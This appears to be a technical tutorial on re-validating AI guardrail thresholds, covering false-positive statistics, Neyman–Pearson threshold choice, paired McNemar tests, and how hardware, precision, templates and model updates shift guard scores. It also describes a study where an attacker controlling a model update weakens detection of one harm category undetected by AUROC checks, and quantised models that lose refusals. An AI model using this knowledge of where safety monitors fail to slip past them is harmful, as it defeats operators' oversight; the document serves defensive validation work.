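# Re-validating AI guardrail thresholds on production hardware and updated models

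## What a guardrail threshold promises and what it depends on

A guardrail screens the requests reaching an AI system, or the system's answers, and intervenes when one looks harmful. Most guardrails give each text a score, higher for text that looks more harmful, and block the text, flag it or escalate it for a closer check when the score crosses a fixed threshold, T. Developers usually choose T offline, by running stored prompts through one version of the model on a development machine and picking the value that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms. The guardrail then runs on different hardware, for live users, and often alongside a model that its maker will later replace. Re-validation means measuring the error rates again on the system as it will run, before anyone trusts T.

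### Where the score comes from

A guard model is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. In the usual design, described in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), a language model reads the user's request, alone or with the answer, and writes a verdict. The written verdict has no score, so a deployer who wants one has to use the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe". The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) directly estimates, at each token of an answer (a word or piece of one), the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. A single cutoff would flag answers because of isolated spikes, so the guard flags an answer when one token scores very high or two in a row score fairly high. This means there are two thresholds to set correctly.

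A probe is a small classifier that needs no separate model. It reads the activations of the backbone, which are the internal numbers the main language model computes anyway while processing a request, so it adds very little computation. (For a guard model, the backbone is the guard model itself.) Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing its answer. The paper's findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

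A classifier that needs little compute can also run before one that needs more, in a cascade. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) puts a small classifier on an ordinary processor in front of a 322-million-parameter model on an AI accelerator. The small classifier estimates the probability that a request breaks the rules, and its confidence is the larger of that probability and its complement. If the confidence reaches a cutoff, θ, the small classifier's verdict stands. Otherwise the request goes to the larger model. Kramár and colleagues use two cutoffs on a probe's score. Requests below the lower cutoff pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and a prompted language model decides the ones in between.

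Anthropic's cascade escalates on a different rule, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe screens all traffic and sends every exchange it flags as suspicious to a stronger classifier, regardless of the probe's confidence. A false alarm at this first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage of an earlier version could escalate about 10% of traffic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The same FPR would make the product unusable at a stage that refuses requests outright. A threshold's error rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happens to requests that cross it.

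### Error rates and the usual way to set T

A guardrail's operating point at a given T is a pair of rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests it flags. Raising T lowers both rates, so lowering the FPR without also lowering the TPR requires a better score.

The common procedure fixes the FPR and accepts whatever TPR comes with it. The deployer picks a target rate α, say 1%, scores a set of stored benign prompts (the benign reference set, C) and takes the value that only a share α of those scores exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as an empirical quantile, which in the notation used here is

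$$T = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where s(x) is the score of prompt x. With 1,000 benign prompts and α = 1%, T lands near the tenth-highest score.

Tied scores can change what a guardrail flags. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set T to the smallest observed benign score that at most 1% of the reference prompts reach. If 30 prompts out of 1,000 share the top score, no observed value qualifies, so their rule makes T infinite and the guardrail flags nothing. It also matters whether the production code flags scores *at or above* T or only scores *above* T, because prompts that score exactly T are flagged only in the first case.

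This calculation uses no harmful prompts. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes this as the method's main practical advantage, because benign traffic is plentiful while new attacks are hard to list and label. As a result, however, meeting the target rate doesn't guarantee that the guardrail will detect harmful prompts.

Targets for the false positive rate tend to be low because most traffic is harmless. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) keeps a classifier's true positive rate at eight times its false positive rate and changes only the share of positive cases. When half the cases were positive, 89% of the flags were correct, compared with 0.8% when one case in a thousand was positive.

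Some developers choose T in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues use the benign rule for the classifier that refuses requests, setting it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. For the first stage of their cascade, they choose a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their stored attacks. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Chen considers only values of θ that keep the average response time under a limit, and picks the one that gives the fewest errors, with an extra penalty for false positives. Chen's cutoff therefore depends partly on the speed of the hardware.

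### What happens when the scores move

Suppose that benign and harmful requests both have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones. Setting T at the 99th percentile of the benign scores, 2.326, gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of about 75%. Now suppose that every score changes while T stays at 2.326.

| Change to every score | FPR | TPR | Benign requests flagged per million | AUROC |
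|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 10,000 | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 34,000 | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 2,400 | 0.983 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 26,000 | 0.983 |

Raising the scores by only half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms, and lowering them by the same amount removes three quarters. The effect is large because T sits in the tail of the benign scores, where the curve is steep relative to its height. The upward shift causes over-flagging, with an FPR well above target, and users will probably complain. Under-flagging after a downward shift is easier to miss because complaints fall while nearly a quarter of the detections are lost.

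The last column holds the measure that papers on detectors most often report. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one. Baygin and colleagues give it as a count over all pairs of a positive case i and a negative case j:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{P \cdot N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j)\Big],$$

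where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases. T does not appear in the formula. Adding 0.5 to every score changes neither side's place in any comparison, and the same goes for any change that keeps the scores in order. A team that re-computes AUROC after a change to the system is therefore checking whether a good threshold *exists*. It learns nothing about the threshold it has. Shire and Kim measured this on real models, where one update took the FPR at a fixed T from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC moved by less than 0.006.

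AUROC can mislead even when nothing has changed since validation. It averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. A detector could miss every attack at every FPR below 1% and still reach an AUROC of 0.99.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with stored benign and malicious examples, against a family of attacks that add a suffix to the request. On Llama-3, the AUROC for these attacks was 0.918, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) caught only 0.2% of them. On Llama-2, the detector caught 11% of the attacks at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attack scores were bunched just below the threshold, so a very small error in placing it determined whether the detector caught almost none of the attacks or all of them.

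AUROC is still worth computing. If it drops, the scores have lost information, and no new value of T will bring that back.

### Scores that are probabilities

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about T. Threshold calibration is the procedure above, which chooses T to meet a target rate. Probability calibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of requests scored 0.8 turn out to be harmful. Two common measures of probability calibration are the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), and the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announces scores of this kind, calibrated to reflect the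 likelihood that content matches a category.

Calibrated probabilities do not by themselves give a known FPR. In the example with two bell curves, suppose the scores are converted into perfectly calibrated probabilities and everything above 0.5 is flagged. If half of all requests are harmful, that cutoff is a raw score of 1.5, with an FPR of 6.7% and a TPR of 93%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, it is a raw score of about 3.8, with an FPR of 0.007% and a TPR of 21%. The probabilities are correct in both cases, but they depend on how common harmful requests are, while the FPR at a fixed raw score depends only on benign requests. This is why Berlin treats the standard methods for fitting probabilities as answers to a different problem.

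A guardrail can also have poor probabilities and a sound threshold. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one set of predictions with the same AUROC, 0.825, and calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope of 1 is ideal, a higher slope means the probabilities are not extreme enough, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. If versions like these differ only by an order-preserving rescaling, the quantile rule gives a different T for each but flags the same requests.

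Published guard models show the same separation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a comparison in which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are among the strongest at classifying text but rank worse on the Brier score. This is a reason to be cautious about reading their scores as risk levels, but it does not show whether either model would hold a 1% FPR.

### What has to stay the same

The promise behind an offline threshold can now be put precisely. In production the FPR is

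$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr\big[\,s(x) \ge T \mid x \text{ is a benign live request}\,\big].$$

The deployer carries only T over from the offline test. The function s now runs on the production stack (the hardware, numerical precision, serving software, prompt format and surrounding services that handle live requests), and x now comes from live users. The offline figure therefore holds only while four things stay as they were:

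- The numerical computation. Another chip, a lower precision or a different software library can round the same sums differently and carry prompts that score close to T across it.
- The backbone. A new version of the model computes different activations or verdict probabilities for the same prompt, so the whole distribution of benign scores can shift or widen around a fixed T.
- The population of requests. Live users may send more high-scoring benign prompts than the reference set contains, and the FPR then rises although no individual score has changed.
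- The service around the guardrail. If the calling code cuts off long inputs the scores can change, and if it stops waiting before the guardrail answers there is no score to compare with T.

These call for different tests. Rerunning the stored prompts through the production stack will detect a change in the computation or the backbone, because the prompts are identical and any difference in scores comes from the stack. It cannot show whether live users write differently from the people who wrote the stored prompts. Delays may not appear until the system is under load. They can affect the choice of cutoff as well as whether a score is available. Chen, for example, ended up with a lower θ on the live server than in offline tests.

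A deployer may also have no control over when the changes happen. OpenAI's moderation models score text from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. According to the developer documentation, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so customers' own policies based on the scores may need recalibration. The same documentation warns that when a moderation step that accompanies a generated answer cannot complete, the result can contain an error instead of scores. The customer's application then has to let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed), and the value of T does not determine which.

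## How many test prompts a re-validation needs

A re-validation counts the flags on a limited number of prompts, and another set of prompts from the same source would give a somewhat different count. Suppose the true FPR at T is 1% and a team tests 1,000 benign prompts. The team should expect ten flags, with a standard deviation of about three. Around 96% of such tests would give between 4 and 16 flags, so the team could easily report an FPR of 0.5% or 1.5% for a threshold that is exactly on target.

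### Planning the benign sample

If the prompts are independent, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Berlin starts from the usual approximate 95% interval for a measured rate q̂:

$$\hat q \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}.$$

For a small target rate p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, so the half-width is about 2√(p/n). A team that tolerates a relative error r wants this half-width to equal rp, which gives the number of prompts:

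$$2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = rp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

| Target FPR | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

At a target of 0.1%, for example, 64,000 benign prompts narrow the range to roughly 0.075%–0.125%. Each column requires a fixed number of expected false alarms (n × p), namely 16, 64 or 400, so a target ten times lower requires ten times as many prompts. Cisco, Berlin's employer, offers the first column (16/p) as a rule of thumb and warns that low targets require far more benign data than people expect.

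A team that only wants to catch large changes needs fewer prompts. In the worst update that Shire and Kim measured, 1,000 benign prompts would have produced about 150 flags instead of ten, a difference that is obvious without a statistical test. Smaller changes are harder to detect, especially decreases, so a sample large enough to detect over-flagging can be too small to detect under-flagging. A team that raises an alarm at 16 or more flags in 1,000, or at 4 or fewer, will notice a doubling of the true FPR from 1% to 2% about 85% of the time, but a halving to 0.5% only 44% of the time.

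### Exact intervals, and what zero false alarms means

The approximate interval works badly when there are few false alarms, and with none it has no width. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the FPR at which the observed count or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the FPR at which the observed count or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Ten false alarms in 1,000 benign prompts give an interval of 0.48% to 1.83%. Berlin reports a credit-card fraud test in which 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions crossed a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.01%. The measured rate was 0.0093%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so even with that many transactions the upper limit was more than three times the lower one.

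If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. Seeing no false alarms in 100 prompts rules out only FPRs above about 3%, three times a 1% target. Ruling out FPRs above 1% takes 299 prompts with no false alarms, and ruling out those above 0.1% takes 2,995.

A run with no flags can also indicate a problem. If the FPR at T were 1%, a run of 1,000 benign prompts would produce no flags only about once in 23,000 tries. More likely, the scores have dropped or the guardrail isn't running.

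### Choosing T so that the true rate stays under the target

Everything so far assumed that T was already fixed. Choosing T from a sample adds another error. Measuring it requires fresh prompts, because the FPR on the prompts used to set T matches the target by construction. In Berlin's test at the 1% setting, the FPR was 0.9999% on the examples used for fitting and 1.023% on fresh ones. The gap is small because the fitting set held almost 60,000 legitimate transactions.

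With smaller test sets, the error in the measured rate matters. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points from the class whose false alarms they wanted to limit. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

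Their remedy comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps the rate of one kind of error and minimizes the other. The deployer scores n benign prompts not used to train the classifier, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th score as T, flagging anything above it. The deployer then only has to choose k.

Let t\* be the unknown score that exactly a share α of benign requests exceeds. The true FPR is above α only if T lies below t\*, which requires at least k of the n scores to lie below t\*. Each score does so with probability 1 − α. The chance of exceeding the target is therefore at most

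$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

The bound is exact when the scores are continuous, meaning in practice that ties are negligible. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The deployer picks a tolerated risk δ, often 5%, and takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no larger than δ. For 1,000 prompts and a 1% target the formula gives:

| Score used as T | Sample prompts above T | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
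|---|---|---|
| Tenth-highest | 9 | 46% |
| Sixth-highest | 5 | 6.6% |
| Fifth-highest | 4 | 2.9% |

So T has to be the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores, not the tenth. This gives an average FPR of about 0.5%, and it lowers the TPR from 75% to about 66% in the earlier example with two bell curves. Using more benign prompts recovers most of that loss. With 10,000 of them, T can be about the 84th-highest score, compared with the 100th under the usual rule.

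The target FPR and confidence level also set a minimum sample size. The safest threshold is the highest score in the sample, for which the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as for a run without false alarms. A 1% target at 95% confidence therefore needs at least 299 benign prompts, and with exactly 299, T must be the highest score. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, sets a threshold on 192 legitimate replies and allows at most three alerts among them, which keeps the measured FPR under 2%. Under the order-statistic rule, a threshold that holds the *true* FPR under 2% with 95% confidence could allow no alerts among those 192 replies.

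Two alternatives have drawbacks at low target rates. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a simpler guarantee for a threshold set on m safe prompts: with probability 1 − δ, the true FPR is at most the target plus √(log(2/δ)/2m). For 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so a 1% target guarantees only that the true FPR is at most 5.3%, with 95% probability. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, remove the minimum sample size by assuming normally distributed data. A guardrail would rely on that assumption far out in the tail, where a small sample has almost no scores to check it against.

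### What the guarantee assumes

The order-statistic guarantee requires the benign sample and the live benign requests to be independent draws from the same distribution, which the 2016 paper lists as a limitation of the method. A larger sample of unrepresentative prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. For a guardrail, both the scores and the prompts therefore have to be current. Shire and Kim point out that scores recorded before a model update may not meet the guarantee's condition. Their own re-set threshold did not have the guarantee, but they note that a threshold set on the new system's scores for benign prompts from the deployment's own users could have it.

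Test results are not independent when many prompts are variations on a few templates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* uses legitimate test replies from 24 request templates, about eight per template, and calculates its intervals for false alarms by resampling whole templates. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. With eight replies per template and a correlation of 0.2, 192 replies carry about as much information as 80 independent ones.

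Mislabelled prompts can set the threshold T too high. Harmful prompts left in the benign set tend to score high, so they occupy the ranks that determine T. If five of them had the top scores in a set of 1,000, the fifth-highest score would be above that of every benign prompt. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that noisy labels make the order-statistic rule too conservative, and corrects this by choosing a lower rank. Without a correction, the guardrail loses detections for no benefit. The same five prompts distort a later measurement in the opposite direction, raising the apparent FPR by up to half a percentage point. Only the few dozen top-scoring "benign" prompts matter, so checking them by hand takes little time.

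### How far a threshold wanders when nothing has changed

Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured the effect of the sample alone. Their detector looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in a model's text to show where the text came from. It has the same threshold problem as a safety guardrail, with unwatermarked text in place of benign requests. They took 1,000 unwatermarked responses, set T on a random 200 for a nominal FPR of 5%, measured the FPR on the other 800, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

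The realised FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. The share of watermarked texts detected averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The model, the detector and the pool of responses were the same every time. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for the FPR at these sample sizes, so nearly all of its spread comes from which 200 responses were used to set T.

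If a team has 200 calibration prompts and its FPR rises from 5% to 8% after a hardware change, the rise is therefore only weak evidence that the hardware had an effect. The team can easily measure this noise for its own guardrail by repeatedly splitting its benign prompts into one part that sets the threshold T and another that tests it. Shire and Kim did this 1,000 times for every combination of update and dataset they tested.

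### Running the same prompts through both systems

To show whether a change to the system moved the FPR, a test should run the same prompts through the old and new systems. If each system gets a separate sample, one may receive harder prompts than the other. Sharing prompts largely removes that source of noise, and any measured difference in FPR then comes from the prompts on which the two systems disagree.

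Suppose both systems score 6,400 benign prompts at the same T. The old one flags 64 (1.00%) and the new one 88 (1.38%). If these counts came from two separate samples, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline. Now suppose the samples are the same and 58 prompts were flagged both times:

| | New system flags | New system passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system flags** | 58 | 6 |
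| **Old system passes** | 30 | 6,306 |

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 36 disagreements. If the change had no effect on the FPR, a disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 has a probability of about 0.00007. The same totals that looked borderline now give strong evidence of a rise. With b prompts newly flagged and c newly passed, the classical statistic is

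$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if nothing has changed. For small counts the exact coin-toss calculation is safer. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version below 25 disagreements and a corrected chi-square from 25 upwards.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied an exact version of the test to language models' benchmark answers. Their results show why the balance between answers that go from right to wrong and answers that go from wrong to right matters more than the total number of changes. Rerunning a model, or changing its serving software or hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the results without a significant loss of accuracy. Two compressed versions of the model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of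 the results. The first lost no measurable accuracy, while the second lost 0.79 percentage points, which the test clearly detected.

Their test is one-sided because they were looking only for models that had got worse. A guardrail's FPR can be too high or too low, so the two-sided version used above fits better.

The paired design also saves prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number needed to detect a difference d between two rates at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success:

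$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{d^2}, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = P_b + P_c - (P_b-P_c)^2,$$

where P_b and P_c are the shares of prompts that change in each direction. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, with 0.6% of benign prompts newly flagged and 0.1% newly passed, the formula gives about 2,200 prompts. Two separate samples would need about 7,700 each. The saving depends on how closely the two systems agree. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models, Kotawala found that the paired formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts. The paper also warns that several common calculators return a figure for separate samples which, after the usual correction for pairing, comes out at half the number really required.

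McNemar's test only checks whether the rate changed. A high p-value may just mean the sample was small, and two systems can agree on every prompt while both flag 3% of benign prompts against a target of 1%. A report should therefore give the new system's FPR with an exact confidence interval, and the change in FPR with its own interval. In the example, the change is +0.38 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.56.

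### A separate sample of harmful prompts

A threshold that meets its FPR target can still miss attacks, so a re-validation also needs labelled harmful prompts, scored on the new system at the T it will use.

Estimating the TPR takes fewer prompts because detections aren't rare. For a TPR near 75%, 300 independent harmful prompts give a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points, and 100 give about ±9. These sample sizes are for a single population of attacks, but a guardrail usually covers several kinds of harm. If 300 prompts are spread evenly over ten categories, each category has 30, and its interval is about ±16 points.

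An overall TPR can hide a collapse in detection of one category of harm. Shire and Kim tested this with an attacker who controls a model update and tries to weaken detection of one kind of harm. The attack succeeded for one of the three categories it targeted, in three of five runs. Checks on AUROC and benign scores did not detect the successful attacks. The researchers later added a check using held-out, labelled harmful prompts from all three categories, and it flagged every successful attack.

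The old and new systems should also score the same harmful prompts, so that McNemar's test can compare detections lost with detections gained. Kübler and colleagues describe ways to combine such tests over several benchmarks, which also work for categories of harm. Their pooled test adds up all the disagreements and is the most sensitive when every category has weakened a little. Their "max drop" test finds the category with the largest standardised loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a loss that large in any category.

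A pooled test and per-category tests can disagree. For example, with ten categories of 100 prompts each, the new system might lose five detections and gain five others in each of nine categories, but lose 16 and gain two in the tenth. The pooled totals are 61 losses and 47 gains, which give a one-sided p-value of about 0.1. Most teams would accept that as noise. The tenth category alone has a p-value of 0.0007, which is still below 0.01 after multiplying by ten to allow for the ten comparisons.

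## Comparing scores on development and production machines

The paired design works for any change to a system, and the simplest change is moving it from one machine to another. Prompts often get different scores on the new machine, even though the weights, the guardrail and T stay the same. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but some are large enough to change the FPR.

### Why the same weights give different scores

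Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds thousands of products to compute a single activation, and each layer starts from the previous layer's rounded results.

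The order of the additions depends on the kernel, which is the routine that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. It splits a long sum into blocks, adds up each block in parallel and then combines the partial sums. The split may be different on another accelerator or in a new version of the serving software.

One machine can also give the same prompt two different scores. A busy server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes how kernels divide their sums. Batch size varies with the load on the server, and in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines argued that this is the main reason identical requests get different outputs. A language model's computation typically contains no operation whose result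 depends on the order in which parallel processors finish, although that unpredictable order had been the usual explanation. The company's post, as quoted in Willison's *11th September 2025* (2025), extends the argument to servers that run on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

The remedy is to use kernels that split their sums the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS has built such kernels into SGLang, its software for serving language models. They would make a guardrail's scores repeatable on one stack, but scores could still differ between two types of chip. Both groups studied the text that models generate, and neither tested a guardrail.

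Lower numerical precision makes rounding coarser. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 2 once gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so most real differences are far smaller.

Rounding can also distort the final score. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996. If the production stack stores a guard model's probability of "unsafe" in this format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds up to 1. A threshold of 0.999, set on a development machine that uses 32-bit numbers, will then flag prompts that scored only 0.9985 on that machine. Applying the threshold to a 32-bit score taken before it is converted to a probability avoids the problem.

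Quantisation is a bigger change because it replaces the weights with 8-bit or 4-bit approximations. Unlike rounding differences from batching, which vary with load, the quantisation error in the weights is the same for every request, so it can push scores consistently in one direction.

The two stacks may also feed the model different text. A production service usually wraps each prompt in a chat template, which adds fixed text and markers showing where the user's turn begins, whereas the offline test may have used the bare prompt. Some templates insert a system instruction that nobody on the team wrote. Shire and Kim found a default system block in the later of two versions of Llama's 8-billion-parameter chat model but not in the earlier one. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, can also change the input, for example by adding a start-of-text marker that the template has already supplied.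 The offline test may also shorten long inputs. Shire and Kim cut every prompt in the first phase of their study to 512 tokens, and a threshold set that way would be untested for a service that scores whole documents.

A change of template can matter much more than rounding. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on a model's uncertainty so that it would answer only when confident enough, aiming for at most 10% errors among the questions it answered. This isn't a safety guardrail, but it resembles the cutoff θ in a cascade. The model (Qwen3-4B) made 7.3% errors with the template used to set the threshold and 7.8% with a more formal wording. With a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same weights and threshold gave a 20.3% error rate, about twice the limit. Resetting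 the threshold on examples in the new template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

### Random differences and systematic shifts

Let d be a prompt's production score minus its development score, and let f(T) be the density of benign scores at T. A positive d turns a pass into a flag if the development score was less than d below T. When the differences are small, this gives two approximations:

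$$\text{share of benign decisions that change} \approx f(T)\,\mathrm{E}|d|, \qquad \text{change in FPR} \approx f(T)\,\mathrm{E}[d],$$

where the averages are over benign prompts that score near T. Differences in opposite directions cancel in the second expression but not in the first.

In the earlier example, where benign scores were normally distributed and T was 2.326, f(T) is 0.0267. Random differences with an average size of 0.01 change about 3 decisions in 10,000, half in each direction, so the FPR stays at 1%. A uniform shift of 0.1 raises the FPR to 1.3%. The table shows these two cases and three others, for 10,000 benign prompts.

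| How production scores differ | Average difference | Newly flagged | Newly passed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly, by 0.01 on average | 0 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1.00% |
| All are 0.1 higher | +0.1 | 30 | 0 | 1.30% |
| All are multiplied by 1.05 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 1.34% |
| Randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 0 | 51 | 21 | 1.29% |
| A random 5% are 1 higher | +0.05 | 41 | 0 | 1.41% |

The average difference over all prompts can therefore mislead. Multiplying every score by 1.05 raises the positive scores and lowers the negative ones, so the average stays the same, but the FPR rises by a third. Small random differences are harmless, but large ones raise the FPR. Far more benign prompts score just below T than just above it, so more of them move up across T than down.

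### Running a parity test

A parity test sends the same stored prompts through both stacks and compares the results prompt by prompt. One workable order is this:

1. Compare the tokens. Log the exact token sequence that reaches the model on each stack. Tokens are whole numbers, so the sequences should match exactly, and the team should fix any mismatch in template, tokeniser or truncation before it looks at scores.
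2. Compare each stack with itself. Score the prompts once on an idle server and once alongside enough other traffic to produce the batch sizes expected in production. This shows how much scores vary when only the load changes.
3. Compare the two stacks under the same realistic load. For each prompt, log the raw score at full precision, the decision, the type of machine and the software version.
4. Count the changed decisions in each direction and apply McNemar's test.
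5. Plot d against the development score, and look hardest at the highest-scoring few per cent of benign prompts, because only differences near T affect decisions.

A team needs far fewer prompts to detect a shift from raw scores than from decisions. Suppose all production scores are 0.1 too high and the team tests 300 benign prompts. There is a 40% chance that no decision changes. But if the random differences are around 0.01, the average difference would be 0.1 with an uncertainty of less than 0.001. To detect the same shift from decisions alone, the team would need about 2,000 prompts. It could then expect six changes, all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.03.

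The benign part of the test needs no new labels, since it only checks whether the same prompt gets the same score on both stacks. The labelled harmful prompts should go through both stacks too, because a drop of 0.1 in every score would lower TPR by about three percentage points in the example.

If a shift appears, the team can find its source by changing one component at a time. For example, it can run the production software on the development chip, and then restore the original precision. This requires the repeat runs from step 2, because without them the team can't tell a small shift from the effect of a busy server.

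### A controlled change of accelerator

Shire and Kim ran Mistral-7B v0.1 with the same weights and prompts on two generations of NVIDIA accelerator, the V100 and the newer A100, and compared the results at 17 layers. Their conditions, fixed in advance, were that activations should differ by at most 0.0001 at every layer and that the ratio of the two false positive rates should stay between 0.5 and 2.

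The first condition failed because activations were bit-identical at only one of the 17 layers and differed by up to 0.156 at the others. The second condition held easily. For a threshold set to a 1% target, the ratio of the FPRs was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer. About 20 of the 2,000 benign prompts in each test crossed the threshold, so even the largest ratio amounts to one extra flag in about 17 tests. AUROC changed by at most 0.000018. The researchers also scored 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms, and the share flagged differed between the chips by at most 0.00014.

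Requiring identical activations would therefore have rejected a change that had almost no effect on the FPR. Shire and Kim still followed their own rule and repeated a set of experiments that had mixed the two chips. None of their registered conclusions changed. Kübler and colleagues' reruns of language models on new hardware support the same conclusion.

The control covers one 7-billion-parameter model and two chips from one manufacturer. It doesn't cover TPUs, or a production stack that also lowers the precision. Shire and Kim's probe reads activations averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, which probably cancels some of the rounding noise, so a probe that reads only the last token might be less stable. The FPR ratio also measures only the net change, so a few prompts could have crossed T in each direction without affecting it.

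### Lower precision

The evidence on quantisation is more worrying but less direct. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It looked for versions that a team would wrongly approve if it checked only text quality. A version met this criterion if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, or improved, while its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

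Nine combinations met the criterion, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantisation methods, although only 11 of the combinations tested used either method. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality score rose by 8.5 points while refusals fell by 68. No combination with five or more bits per weight met the criterion. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the test items, and none of the nine classifications changed.

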